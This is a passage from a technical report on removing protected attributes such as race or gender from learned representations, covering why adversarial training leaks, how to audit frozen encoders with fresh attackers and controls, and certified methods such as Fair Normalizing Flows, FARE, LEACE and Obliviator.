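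Balunović and colleagues tested adversarial training on a problem with a known perfect solution. Each input is a point in the plane. One group's points cluster around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the other's around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label is positive if both coordinates have the same sign. Multiplying the second group's points by −1 makes the two groups identical, and the sign of the first coordinate still gives the label almost perfectly. Hiding the group therefore doesn't require giving up any task performance, yet adversarial training rarely hid it in 100 runs with different random seeds. They explain that the optimisation can get stuck and that the adversary covers only one family of predictors. A stronger critic addresses the limited range of predictors but not the optimisation problem.

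Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by using a critic whose mistakes raise the penalty. If the encoder computes Z from X and independent noise, then

I(Z;T) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|T)

The method bounds the first term from above with a fixed prior and the second from below with a contrastive critic, similar to InfoNCE. A weak critic underestimates the second term, and because that term is subtracted, the estimated leak is too high. The encoder therefore can't lower the penalty by making the critic worse.

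But in their main experiments, they doubled the second term because this gave better results. With exact values, the penalty then equals I(Z;T) − I(Z;X|T), which is no longer an upper bound. The encoder can lower it by storing more detail about differences within each group, even if Z reveals just as much about T. Balunović and colleagues instead use an encoder whose output densities they can calculate. This limited any attacker's balanced accuracy to 61.12% under the estimated data distribution, with a task accuracy of 84.43%.

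## Auditing the finished representation with fresh attackers

During training, every measurement of leakage comes from a critic whose estimate the encoder is being trained to lower. Once training ends, a developer can freeze the encoder and train new attackers on Z. The encoder can't adapt to them, and because Z is now fixed, the developer can use slow methods, large networks and many attempts.

### An adversary at chance and an identical attacker above it

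The classic demonstration is Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained classifiers on tweets and used gradient reversal to hide the writer's race, gender or age. Each classifier predicted either whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, balanced so that a blind guess was right half the time. The race labels are proxies that an earlier model inferred from the writer's location and choice of words.

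In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the same training tweets. It reached 56.0% on the same development tweets. With 10,000 tweets the standard error is half a percentage point, so sampling error can't explain a gap of seven points. The adversary was evidently large enough to find the information, since an attacker with the same architecture found it once the encoder was frozen.

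Even this test favoured the encoder, because the attacker learned from the same representations the adversary had trained on. On 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7% accuracy. For a balanced attribute, that accuracy requires at least 0.019 nats of mutual information, compared with 0.0072 for 56.0%.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder and adversary had cleaned only the tweets they trained on, and found that even those were not fully cleaned. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3% across the four combinations of task and attribute, but would have scored about 50% if the information had been removed.

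The other tasks gave similar results. The last column shows how far the adversary's accuracy was from 50% in either direction, since anyone can reverse its answers.

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Adversary's distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 1.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 3.9 |
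| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.4 |

Adversarial training cut the attacker's advantage over guessing by more than half for race in the sentiment task, but by only about a sixth for gender. This difference did not show in the adversary's own score. The representation whose adversary scored closest to 50% retained more of the protected information than the one whose adversary scored 49.0%.

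Elazar and Goldberg then strengthened the adversary while keeping the attacker at 300 hidden units. They tried adversaries with 500 to 8,000 hidden units, penalty weights up to five times the standard, and several adversaries at once, each initialized differently. The table shows how far the attacker's accuracy was from 50%, in percentage points.

| Attribute | Standard adversary | Larger adversary | Heavier penalty | Two, three and five adversaries |
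|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (sentiment task) | 6.0 | 6.2 to 8.1 | 7.3 to 10.2 | 7.4, 6.5, 4.8 |
| Gender | 8.5 | 5.4 to 8.9 | 4.9 to 7.2 | 6.4, 4.9, 4.1 |
| Age | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.2 | 3.2 to 8.5 | 8.8, 6.7, 5.7 |

Only the setting with five adversaries hid all three attributes better than the standard setting, and the attacker still reached 54.1% to 55.7% accuracy. With ten adversaries, the task classifier learned nothing. With the heaviest penalty, the sentiment classifier also did no better than guessing, so the table omits that run. Differences of about one percentage point between settings are within sampling error, and no setting hid any attribute completely.

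They also trained on data in which sentiment and race were associated. They trained and tested the attacker on data in which the two were independent, so that it could not score well just by recognising the sentiment. The attacker reached 60.6% after standard adversarial training and 58.6% with five adversaries, but 62.0% to 69.4% with larger adversaries or heavier penalties.

Attackers were also much more accurate on some tweets than the 56% average suggests. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the standard experiment ten times and looked for development tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers labelled the same way. They found 946, and the majority label was correct for 776 of them (82%). Ten attackers guessing independently would agree this often on only about 215 tweets, and their majority label would be correct for about half of those.

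### The same gap in a 2026 study

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* describes a network that estimates a mouse's age from its gene activity. Its encoder was also trained to hide the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the source dataset. The adversary had a shared layer block 256 units wide and a separate branch for each attribute, and it received five updates for every two adversarial updates of the encoder.

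After training, a logistic regression still recovered considerable information about these attributes. Its accuracy mostly fell as the penalty weight rose from 0 to 50, but not at every step, and it stayed above the same classifier's accuracy with shuffled labels. The adversary's limited capacity is unlikely to be the main reason for this leakage, because the successful attacker was linear and therefore simpler than the adversary. A more flexible attacker might have recovered more.

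### The procedure

A developer can carry out the audit in six steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and save everything that will leave the system, in exactly the form that recipients will get. If the released version contains noise, attack the noisy version.
2. Divide the people or sources into three groups that the encoder has never seen. Use one group to train attackers, one to choose among them and one for the final test.
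3. Train new attackers from scratch on each released layer and output, and on all of them together. Vary the attackers' family, size, preprocessing and training time, and start each one several times from different random weights.
4. Choose the strongest attacker on the second group and measure it once on the third, both overall and among cases with the same task label.
5. Repeat the whole process with planted leaks and with shuffled labels.
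6. Report the strongest result with its confidence interval, along with the attackers tried and the number of labelled cases they had.

### Splitting by person or source

If the same person appears in the training and test sets, an attacker can predict an attribute by recognising the person. Chhaglani (2026), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, audited four widely used networks that turn sound into vectors for tasks such as detecting alarms or coughs. A logistic regression predicted the speaker's gender from these vectors with a balanced accuracy of 73% to 100%. But the data were 100 two-second clips from five speakers, and clips from the same speaker could be in both sets. Chhaglani therefore limits the gender result to those speakers.

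Recognising the speakers could account for much of that accuracy. With a single clip per speaker to learn from, an attacker identified the speaker 72% of the time on the leakiest network. There were three men and two women, so if the wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other speakers, looking up the guessed speaker's gender would give a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. The gender attacker had about 75 training clips instead of five, so it could probably recognise the speakers more reliably.

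The same question applies to the gender and age labels in the tweets Elazar and Goldberg used, since those labels came from only 436 users. If the same users appear on both sides of the split, part of the score may come from recognizing an author's style.

Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, matches each claim about leakage to the split between training and test data that can support it. The audit covers three networks that turn EEG recordings of brain activity into vectors, from which the attacker tries to recover spectral features, which describe how strong each frequency is. If the training and test recordings come from the same people, a successful attack shows leakage only about people the attacker already has data on. A time gap between the two sets ensures that the attacker isn't just matching adjacent stretches of one recording. Only a split by person supports a claim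 about new people. Claims about identity need a different set-up, in which the attacker has reference recordings of the candidates.

When the data were split by person, the spectral features remained predictable in all eight of Tai's settings, although the main setting covers just 20 people. The same vectors had looked safe in other privacy tests. Tai found no sign that they reproduced the raw recording, and attempts to tell whether someone's data had been in the training set had little success. An auditor therefore can't use a test for another kind of leakage in place of an attack on T.

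Tai also trained an attacker on one network's vectors and applied it to another's by fitting a linear map between the two sets of vectors. This worked in all six directions. A recipient may therefore not need labelled examples from the released encoder, provided they have recordings that have passed through both networks.

Sometimes T is the source itself, like the dataset of origin in the mouse study. The data then can't be split by source, because the attacker would have to predict values that were missing from its training data. The result therefore applies only to known sources.

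### Making the attackers strong enough

Different kinds of attacker find different leaks. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, removed an attribute from a language model's representations and attacked the results with three families of classifier. The column headings give the share of the largest class, which is the accuracy of always guessing that class.

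| Attacker | Gender in biographies (53.7%) | Dialect in tweets, mention task (50.1%) | Dialect in tweets, sentiment task (63.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the mention task, an auditor who used only the neural network would have reported 52.9%. The nearest-neighbour attacker, which looks up the most similar cases, reached 57.3%. For a balanced attribute, reaching 57.3% requires more than six times as much information as reaching 52.9%. On the sentiment task, the neural network scored higher, and the nearest-neighbour attacker scored below a constant guess.

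The result also depends on the attacker's size and on luck in training. For their main results, Simai and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers, trained it three times and kept the highest score. They point out that much earlier work relied on the default network in the scikit-learn library, which has one hidden layer of 100 units and can make erasure look better than it is. Akbari and colleagues report the highest score from ten attackers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines). They also found that reducing the number of dimensions in Z often made attackers more accurate, so some earlier attacks had failed because the representation was hard to learn from.

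An attacker who knows how the developer processed Z can try to reverse the processing. Simai and colleagues tested MiMiC, a published method that edits representations with a linear map and a shift, on prompts labelled toxic or non-toxic. New attackers predicted toxicity from the edited representations with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as the 71.4% achievable from a prompt's topic alone. When the researchers applied the inverse of the map before the attack, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited representations. Inverting the map can't add information, so the first attackers had missed information about toxicity that was still in the edited representations.

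Song and Shmatikov found that their neural attackers did much better than the logistic regression that earlier work had used on such representations. Their experiment on identifying people from faces also shows that an audit can underestimate how much the unprotected representation leaks. An ordinary attacker identified the person 33.7% of the time when the representation was trained without an adversary and 30.2% when it was trained with one. Their de-censoring attack reached 40.4% on the adversarially trained representation, higher than the ordinary attacker's score on the unprotected one.

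Research on a different threat, the reconstruction of training images from a model, supports the same conclusion. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), simple changes that adapted the attack to each model raised measured leakage by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. The largest increases were among the defences with the strongest reported privacy. A defence can look strong because the standard attack is poorly suited to it, so an auditor should spend the most effort on the representations that appear safest.

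Simai and colleagues trained their eraser with five random seeds and reported the run with the best balance of usefulness and leakage. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it favours lucky runs. A developer has to audit the particular encoder they will release.

### How many test cases the audit needs

For a balanced attribute and n independent test cases, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5/√n. With 10,000 cases, that is 0.5 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 51% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 52%.

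To plan an audit, the developer chooses the smallest true accuracy a that the test should detect. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the number of cases is

n = [ (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a))) / (a − 0.5) ]²

| Attacker's true accuracy | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50.5% | 62,000 |
| 51% | 15,500 |
| 52% | 3,900 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 60% | 150 |

Detecting an advantage half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. With 118 people, the speech study described at the start of this report could reliably detect only attackers with a true accuracy of about 61% or more.

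These numbers are counts of independent cases, and several recordings of one person aren't independent. If each person contributes m recordings, and the correlation between the attacker's successes on two recordings of the same person is r, the effective number of cases is n/(1 + (m − 1)r). If 100 people contribute 100 recordings each and r is 0.1, the 10,000 recordings are worth about 920 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.6 points instead of 0.5. A simple way to get the right interval is to resample people, keeping each person's recordings together, and recalculate the accuracy each time.

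A rare attribute also makes the audit less precise. If 100 of 10,000 people have a condition, the attacker's measured accuracy in that group has a standard error of about 5 points. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two groups, then has a standard error of about 2.5 points, the same as in a test of 400 people split evenly between the groups.

Trying many attackers, however, makes it more likely that one will appear to succeed by chance. If ten attackers have learned nothing and their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level, and with 10,000 cases the best score is 50.8% on average. Choosing the attacker on one group of people and testing it on another removes this bias. An auditor without enough data for that can use a stricter threshold for each attacker. With ten attackers, the threshold becomes 0.5%, which raises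 the number of cases needed to detect 51% from 15,500 to about 29,000.

Overall accuracy is also a poor test for leaks that affect only a few people. In the earlier example where Z exposes 1% of people, it takes 62,000 cases to distinguish the best attacker's 50.5% accuracy from chance. But in a test on 10,000 people, that attacker would be right about all of the roughly 100 people it was most confident about. The audit should report accuracy among the most confident predictions as well as overall accuracy.

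### Positive and negative controls

A score near 50% could mean that Z reveals little or that the attackers are weak. Testing the attackers on the leak planted earlier to test a critic, a bit that matches a balanced T 56% of the time, helps show which. A competent attacker should reach at least about 56%, and about 430 test cases are enough to distinguish that from chance. If the attackers miss the planted leak, their failure on the real representation is not evidence that Z reveals little.

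Harder controls imitate the less obvious forms in which an encoder can hide information:

- Multiply the planted bit by 0.01, which slows down an attacker that does not rescale its inputs.
- Replace it with two bits that are random individually but whose exclusive or matches T 56% of the time. Every linear attacker will miss this leak.
- Pass Z and the planted bit together through a fixed one-to-one network that mixes the coordinates.

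The planted bit carries the same 0.0072 nats of information about T in each case, so any difference in the attackers' scores comes from how hard the leak is to learn. Lowering the match rate until the attackers fail gives the smallest leak of each form that the audit can detect with the available data.

An encoder trained without the penalty is another useful positive control. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker recovered race from such an encoder 64.5% of the time. If an attacker can't recover the attribute from the unpenalised encoder, it isn't strong enough to test the penalised one.

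Negative controls check that a successful attack is real. The auditor shuffles the values of T, repeats the whole process, including the choice of the best attacker, and records the final score. If there is no leak, the real score will exceed all the scores from 19 shuffles at most 5% of the time. A score well above chance on shuffled labels usually points to a mistake, such as duplicate cases in the training and test sets. Tai used random vectors as well as shuffled ones, and counted only the amount by which the attacker's score exceeded the higher of the two control scores.

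The shuffling has to follow the structure of the data. In an audit like Chhaglani's, shuffling labels clip by clip would bring the attacker down to chance and suggest there was no problem. Shuffling them between speakers, so that all of a speaker's clips share one label, would reveal the problem, because an attacker that recognises voices could then predict even a made-up attribute.

### What a high score does not establish

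An attacker may predict T from features that belong to the task. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022), one task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute to remove is the presence of negation words such as "nobody" or "never". Contradiction and negation words often occur together. After adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy levelled off near the share of cases in which the contradiction and negation labels matched, rather than falling to 50%.

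If the task and negation labels match in 80% of cases, an attacker can predict the negation label from the task label alone with 80% accuracy, even after the negation features have been successfully removed. But Kumar and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that an attacker can get exactly the same accuracy from a representation that still contains those features, so the score alone doesn't show whether they were removed.

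The remedy is to test the attacker separately on examples that share a task label, for example with the conditional AUROC that He and colleagues applied to chest X-rays. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses a separate linear attacker for each task class and adds a nonlinear attacker. There too, low linear leakage overall did not guarantee low leakage within the classes.

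Kumar and colleagues also prove that an attacker may rely partly on task features even if the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. The attacker's weights can therefore mislead someone trying to locate the attribute inside the model. This matters less for privacy, because a recipient can use any feature that helps.

Nor does a successful attack show that the model uses the attribute in its decisions. For this, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score:

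score = |1 − A/A*|

A is the model's accuracy on cases that go against the usual association, such as contradictions without negation words. A* is the accuracy, on the same cases, of a classifier that could not learn the association because its training data had only one value of T. If A is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25. A model that doesn't rely on the attribute should score close to zero.

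In their experiments, adversarial training lowered this score for the contradiction task, but not to zero, and it made no significant difference on two sets of tweets. When they started adversarial training from a classifier that did not rely on the attribute, the resulting classifier did rely on it. A developer who cares about fair or robust decisions should run this test as well as the attacks. The attacks are still needed if outsiders will receive Z, because outsiders can use information that the model doesn't use.

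### Which step catches which failure

| Audit step | Failure it can catch | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Train a copy of the adversary on the frozen encoder | The adversary was out of date | The copy beats the adversary's final score |
| Use several families and sizes of attacker | The critic could not express the pattern | One family succeeds while others stay near chance |
| Rescale Z, reduce its dimensions, undo known maps and train for longer | Z is hard to learn from | The score rises although the information has not |
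| Attack every released layer, including scores before a ReLU | The penalty silenced an output or covered the wrong layer | Another layer reveals more than the penalised one |
| Attack all released items together | Information is split between them | The joint attack beats the best single one |
| Attack within each task label | The task label hides or imitates leakage | The attacker beats chance among cases with the same label |
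| Test on new people, with every value of T present | Removal worked only for the training data | The score is higher for new people or for missing values of T |
| Check the most confident predictions | A few people are fully exposed | A small group has near-perfect accuracy |
| Plant leaks of known size | The attackers are too weak or have too little data | They miss the planted leak |
| Shuffle labels between people | The attack exploits a flaw in the test | The score stays above chance |

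### What a failed attack leaves open

An audit can detect information about T in Z, but it can't rule it out. If an attacker beats chance on new people by more than sampling error, and the controls behave as expected, Z contains information about T, even if other attackers later fail. If every attacker fails, the confidence interval applies only to those attackers. An attacker that scores 50.0% on 10,000 people is unlikely to exceed 51% in the wider population, but that result sets no limit on a different attacker's accuracy. Balunović and colleagues, for example, needed only simple preprocessing to break a representation on which an attacker like the training adversary had scored 50%.

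A pass is more informative after more attempts, but it still doesn't put a bound on leakage. Planted leaks show which forms of leakage the attackers can find, but the encoder may have used a form that nobody planted. Recipients may also have more labelled data than the auditor, or know how the developer trained the encoder. They can keep copies of the representation and try again when better attacks appear.

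## Guarantees and removal methods that need no trained critic

Proving that a representation leaks little requires a calculation that covers every possible attacker, because a trained attacker can only prove that leakage exists. When T has two values, that calculation depends only on the statistical distance D between the two groups' distributions of Z.

### The best attacker's accuracy

The earlier limit of 1/2 + D/2 on an attacker's accuracy assumed groups of equal size. Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight, so for that measure the limit holds whatever their sizes, and the best attacker reaches it:

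best attacker's balanced accuracy = (1 + D)/2

The best attacker guesses the group in which the observed z is more probable. Suppose Z has three possible values, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in group 0 and 20%, 30% and 50% in group 1. The best attacker guesses group 0 for the first value and group 1 for the third, and the two guesses are equally good for the second. D is 0.3, so this attacker's balanced accuracy is 65%.

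A later classifier that sees only Z is itself a yes-or-no test, so its rates of positive predictions in the two groups differ by at most D.

To calculate D, a developer has to know how probable each z is in each group. With an ordinary neural encoder, this is infeasible even if the developer knows the exact distribution of the inputs, because many inputs can lead to the same z and the network has no inverse for finding them all and adding up their probabilities. Counting samples doesn't work either. If Z is continuous, no value occurs twice, so each observed z appears in only one group and the counts give a D of 1, even if the two distributions are identical. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on D. To get an upper bound, the developer has to restrict the encoder.

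### Invertible encoders with known densities

Fair Normalizing Flows, the method of Balunović and colleagues, uses a separate invertible network for each group. Each z then comes from exactly one input x in each group, and

density of z in group t = density of x in group t × compression around x

For example, if the encoder compresses the region around x to half its volume, the density doubles. A developer who knows the input densities can therefore calculate the density of z in both groups and carry out the best attack exactly.

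D has no useful gradient because the best attacker's guesses are all-or-nothing, so training instead lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two groups in both directions, along with the task loss. By Pinsker's inequality, D² is at most a quarter of the sum of the two divergences.

If the inputs are categories, the best encoder doesn't need training. Balunović and colleagues prove that D is smallest when the developer ranks each group's inputs by probability and gives inputs of equal rank the same z. In the three-value example, this swaps the first and third values in group 1, and D falls from 0.3 to zero. But the swap can make z useless for the task. If the first value meant a positive label in both groups, it now mixes positive cases from group 0 with negative cases from group 1. A second mapping therefore matches only inputs with the same predicted label. The encoder chooses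 between the two mappings at random, and a setting controls how often it uses each.

The last step is to estimate D by applying the best attack to n samples from each group. The estimate is at most ε too low, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ 2 ln( 2 / (1 − √(1−δ)) ) / ε²

With ε and δ both set to 0.05, this requires 3,496 samples per group. A margin of 0.05 in D corresponds to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. A margin of 0.01 requires 25 times as many samples, but a developer with a density model can generate them.

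On the Adult census data, an attacker trained on the representation reached a balanced accuracy of 59.56%, just below the calculated limit of 61.12%. Task accuracy was about 1.5 points lower than with the three adversarial methods that stronger attackers had broken. The loss of accuracy was much larger on a dataset of US communities, where the positive label applies to 71% of one group and 18% of the other.

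| Weight on hiding T | Statistical distance D | Limit on attackers' balanced accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 76.5% | 83% |
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 61.5% | 69% |

These limits apply to every attacker who sees only Z, but they assume that the input densities are correct, and in the experiments those densities were estimates from other models. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each group's estimated density is within a statistical distance of 0.05 of the true one, the true D is at most 0.10 above the calculated one. The limit of 61.12% would then become 66.12%. But the developer can't measure the error in the densities. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues point out in *FARE* (2023) that estimating a density with high confidence generally requires restrictive assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the density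 can change.

An error in the densities matters because an invertible encoder discards no information. If the density model misses a difference between the groups, training does not push the encoder to align them in that respect, and the difference can remain in Z while the calculated D is close to zero. Balunović and colleagues found that attackers with two hidden layers of 50 units stayed within the calculated limits. This is encouraging, but such a test can reveal a bad density estimate only if the attacker can exploit it.

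The encoder also needs each person's group as an input, so the developer has to collect T for everyone whose data passes through it. To make density estimation easier, Balunović and colleagues dropped some input features, which alone reduced accuracy on a set of health records from 80.1% to 76.1%.

### A finite set of representations

FARE avoids density estimation by allowing the encoder only k different outputs, called cells. The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their features and gives everyone who reaches the same leaf the same representation. Because values of Z repeat, the developer can count how many members of each group are in each cell. The earlier coin-flip argument, that samples alone can't provide an upper limit on information, doesn't apply because it holds only when values of Z never repeat.

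If the groups are equally large, the best attacker's accuracy is the average, over people, of the larger group's share of their cell. The tree therefore looks for splits that separate the task labels while keeping the groups evenly mixed. Jovanović and colleagues then calculate the certificate in four steps:

1. Freeze the tree and use the training data to bound the size of each group in the population.
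2. On validation data that played no part in training the tree, calculate an upper limit on each group's share of each cell. They use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution of the counts.
3. On test data, average the cells' limits over people, after adjusting for the sizes of the groups, and add an allowance for sampling error. The result, S, limits the best attacker's balanced accuracy.
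4. Report 2S − 1 as an upper limit on D.

The three sources of error have failure probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence. The 4% is split among the cells, so adding cells widens every interval. If the groups are equal in size and Z reveals nothing, the certificate for 10,000 people is still about 0.09 with ten equal cells and about 0.35 with 100, even without the allowance for group sizes.

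Jovanović and colleagues set five requirements for a practical certificate:

- It holds with high probability for the dataset the developer has, and not just on average over possible datasets.
- It holds for a finite sample. Adversarial training fails here because it replaces the best attacker with an approximation of unknown quality.
- It makes no assumptions about the distribution of the data, which rules out guarantees that depend on estimated densities.
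- It covers every kind of classifier that a recipient might train.
- It gives a value below 1 on real data, since D can never exceed 1 anyway.

FARE meets all five. The table shows how its certificate varies with the emphasis on hiding T and the maximum number of cells.

| Emphasis on hiding T | Maximum cells | Task accuracy | Difference in positive predictions between groups | Certificate for D | Limit on attackers' balanced accuracy |
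|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 51.4% |
| Strong | 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 | 52.1% |
| Strong | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 54.1% |
| Medium | 8 | 80.0% | 0.057 | 0.113 | 55.7% |
| Medium | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 | 59.6% |
| Weak | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 | 65.2% |

Holding every attacker to about 52% lowered task accuracy by roughly four points compared with the most accurate tree in the table. The difference between groups that a certificate allows can also be much larger than the difference ordinary classifiers produce. In the weak setting, the classifier's rate of positive predictions differed between the groups by only 0.058, but the certificate allows a difference of 0.303.

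The certificate exceeds the measured difference partly because other classifiers trained on the same representation can discriminate more than the original one. On the health records, where T is whether someone is over 60, a representation with a task accuracy of 79.3% had a difference of 26.2 points and a certificate of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on it, half of them to discriminate as much as possible. Several discriminated more than the original, but all stayed below the certificate.

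FARE can lose more accuracy when recipients use its representations for new tasks. For one set of diagnoses, a classifier whose rate of positive predictions differed by at most 0.20 between the groups reached 74.4% accuracy with FARE and 78.3% with a method that offers no certificate. FARE's certificate for that limit was a weak 0.55. Lowering the limit to 0.05 reduced the certificate to 0.12 and accuracy to 69.5%.

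The 95% confidence applies to a single encoder chosen before the developer sees its certificate. A developer who trains 20 trees and releases the one with the lowest certificate should calculate each certificate at a failure probability of 0.25%. The certificate also applies only to the population that the data came from. For a conditional target, the developer can run the same procedure separately for each group of people who share a task label.

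### Compression in place of an adversary

Neither invertible networks nor decision trees suit every problem. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, keep an ordinary neural encoder that adds noise to its output, and replace the adversary with a decoder that reconstructs X from Z and T together. Their bound is

I(Z;T) ≤ I(Z;X) + reconstruction loss − H(X|T)

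where the reconstruction loss is the average of −ln p(x|z,t) under the decoder. Training lowers the first two terms, which reward Z for holding little information about the input while still allowing a good reconstruction. The decoder already receives T, so storing T in Z adds to the compression term without improving the reconstruction.

The encoder and decoder are trained to minimize the same loss, which avoids the opposing objectives that make adversarial training unstable. A poor decoder also can't make a leak look smaller, because worse reconstruction raises the bound. Gupta and colleagues later built on the same identity, using a contrastive critic that also has this property.

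However, the bound doesn't give the developer a usable number, because nobody knows the value of H(X|T) for realistic inputs. Training can ignore this term, since it depends only on the data. The bound also holds only if the encoder computes Z from X and independent noise, and the estimate of I(Z;X) is not too low.

Moyer and colleagues compute that estimate from the KL divergences between the noise distributions of every pair of inputs in a batch. The average over all pairs is exactly CLUB for Z and X with the true conditional, so it is a valid upper bound but can be very loose. Suppose an encoder maps half of the inputs to −5 and half to 5, with noise of variance 1. Z carries at most 0.693 nats about the input, but the average over pairs is 25 nats. Much of the penalty's effect can therefore be to pull distant representations together.

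On the Adult data, the representation from Moyer and colleagues' method leaked less about sex than its competitors, but an attacker trained afterwards still predicted sex with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for a constant guess. The attacker reached 88.8% on an adversarial method and 88.2% on a method that matches the groups' distributions. By Fano's inequality, Z must contain at least 0.10 nats about sex after Moyer and colleagues' method and at least 0.28 after the adversarial one. Task accuracy was 84.2% with Moyer and colleagues' method and 83.1% with the adversarial one.

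On 1,000 German credit records, the attacker did worse than a constant guess. But the task classifier reached only 71.0% accuracy, against 69.5% for a constant guess, so the representation carried little information about the task either.

### Critics that a formula can solve

Other methods keep a critic but restrict it to a family of functions simple enough to calculate the best one directly. The critic then never lags behind the encoder, but it can still miss patterns that no function in the family can detect.

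The sliced penalty of Chen, Sun and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw random directions and project Z onto them, so that each projection is a single number. If T is a vector, project it in the same way.
2. Calculate several powers of each projection, which allows curved patterns as well as straight ones.
3. Use canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted sum of Z's features and the weighted sum of T's features that correlate most strongly. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution for the sample.
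4. Update the encoder to lower that correlation, then draw new directions.

The method rests on the fact that Z and T are independent exactly when every projection of Z is independent of every projection of T. In practice, the penalty checks only some directions and a limited set of curves. If T is the exclusive or of two bits of Z, the square of a projection contains the product of those bits, so it can detect a dependence that a linear critic would miss. But powers up to the third contain products of at most three bits, so they can't detect an exclusive or of four. The sliced penalty therefore doesn't guarantee independence, although it left less dependence than the neural critics in all four earlier comparisons.

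LEACE uses the simplest family, linear functions, and needs no training loop. Akbari and colleagues describe it as a least-squares method that produces an oblique projection. For a binary T, let d be the difference between the two groups' average representations, m the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of Z. LEACE replaces each z with

z − d × [ dᵀΣ⁻¹(z − m) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d ]

This moves both groups' averages to m, so the result is linearly guarded. The formula doesn't use a person's own T, so the developer needs that attribute only for fitting.

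LEACE also changes the representation as little as possible. Suppose Z has two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and only the first coordinate's average differs between groups. Setting the first coordinate to zero would remove the linear link, with a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second coordinate, which is 0.8 times the second coordinate. This also removes the linear link, because the second coordinate's average is the same in each group, and the mean squared change is 0.36.

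LEACE's guarantee is exact for linear predictors on the data used for fitting, and approximate on new data. It doesn't cover nonlinear attackers, which still performed well on the celebrity photographs. The chest X-ray results show that LEACE can also reduce a linear classifier's performance when T and Y are associated.

### Kernel penalties against nonlinear attackers

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, extends this approach to nonlinear patterns by comparing similarities. A kernel gives each pair of representations a score that is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. For a binary T, the penalty is proportional to

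average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

In the earlier example, Z is always 0 in one group and equally often −1 or 1 in the other, and a linear critic misses the difference. With a similarity of e^(−distance²), the average similarity is 1 within the first group, 0.51 within the second and 0.37 between the two, so the expression comes to 0.77. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, the expression is zero only if Z and T are independent.

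A finite sample gives no such assurance, because the width of the kernel determines which patterns the penalty detects. If the two groups alternate in bands much narrower than the kernel, the three averages are almost equal even though a fine-grained attacker can separate the groups. Akbari and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a four-layer encoder with this penalty in a single stage. Neural attackers performed at chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow kernel reached about 80%.

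Obliviator works in small stages to avoid this. In each stage, a network with one hidden layer lowers the penalty while preserving similarity to the original representation and to the task labels, if available. An eigenvalue calculation then selects smooth functions of Z that keep this useful content and have no covariance with the corresponding functions of T. These functions of Z become the input for the next stage. On biographies encoded by the language model BERT, the process took 8 to 13 minutes on one graphics card.

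The accuracy lost by erasing T depends heavily on how strongly T and Y are associated. In one experiment, Y was whether a tweet is happy or sad, and T was the writer's race, inferred from dialect. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English and set the share among sad tweets to one minus that. The table gives sentiment accuracy at each level of erasure.

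| Attackers' accuracy on race | 50% share | 60% share | 70% share | 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

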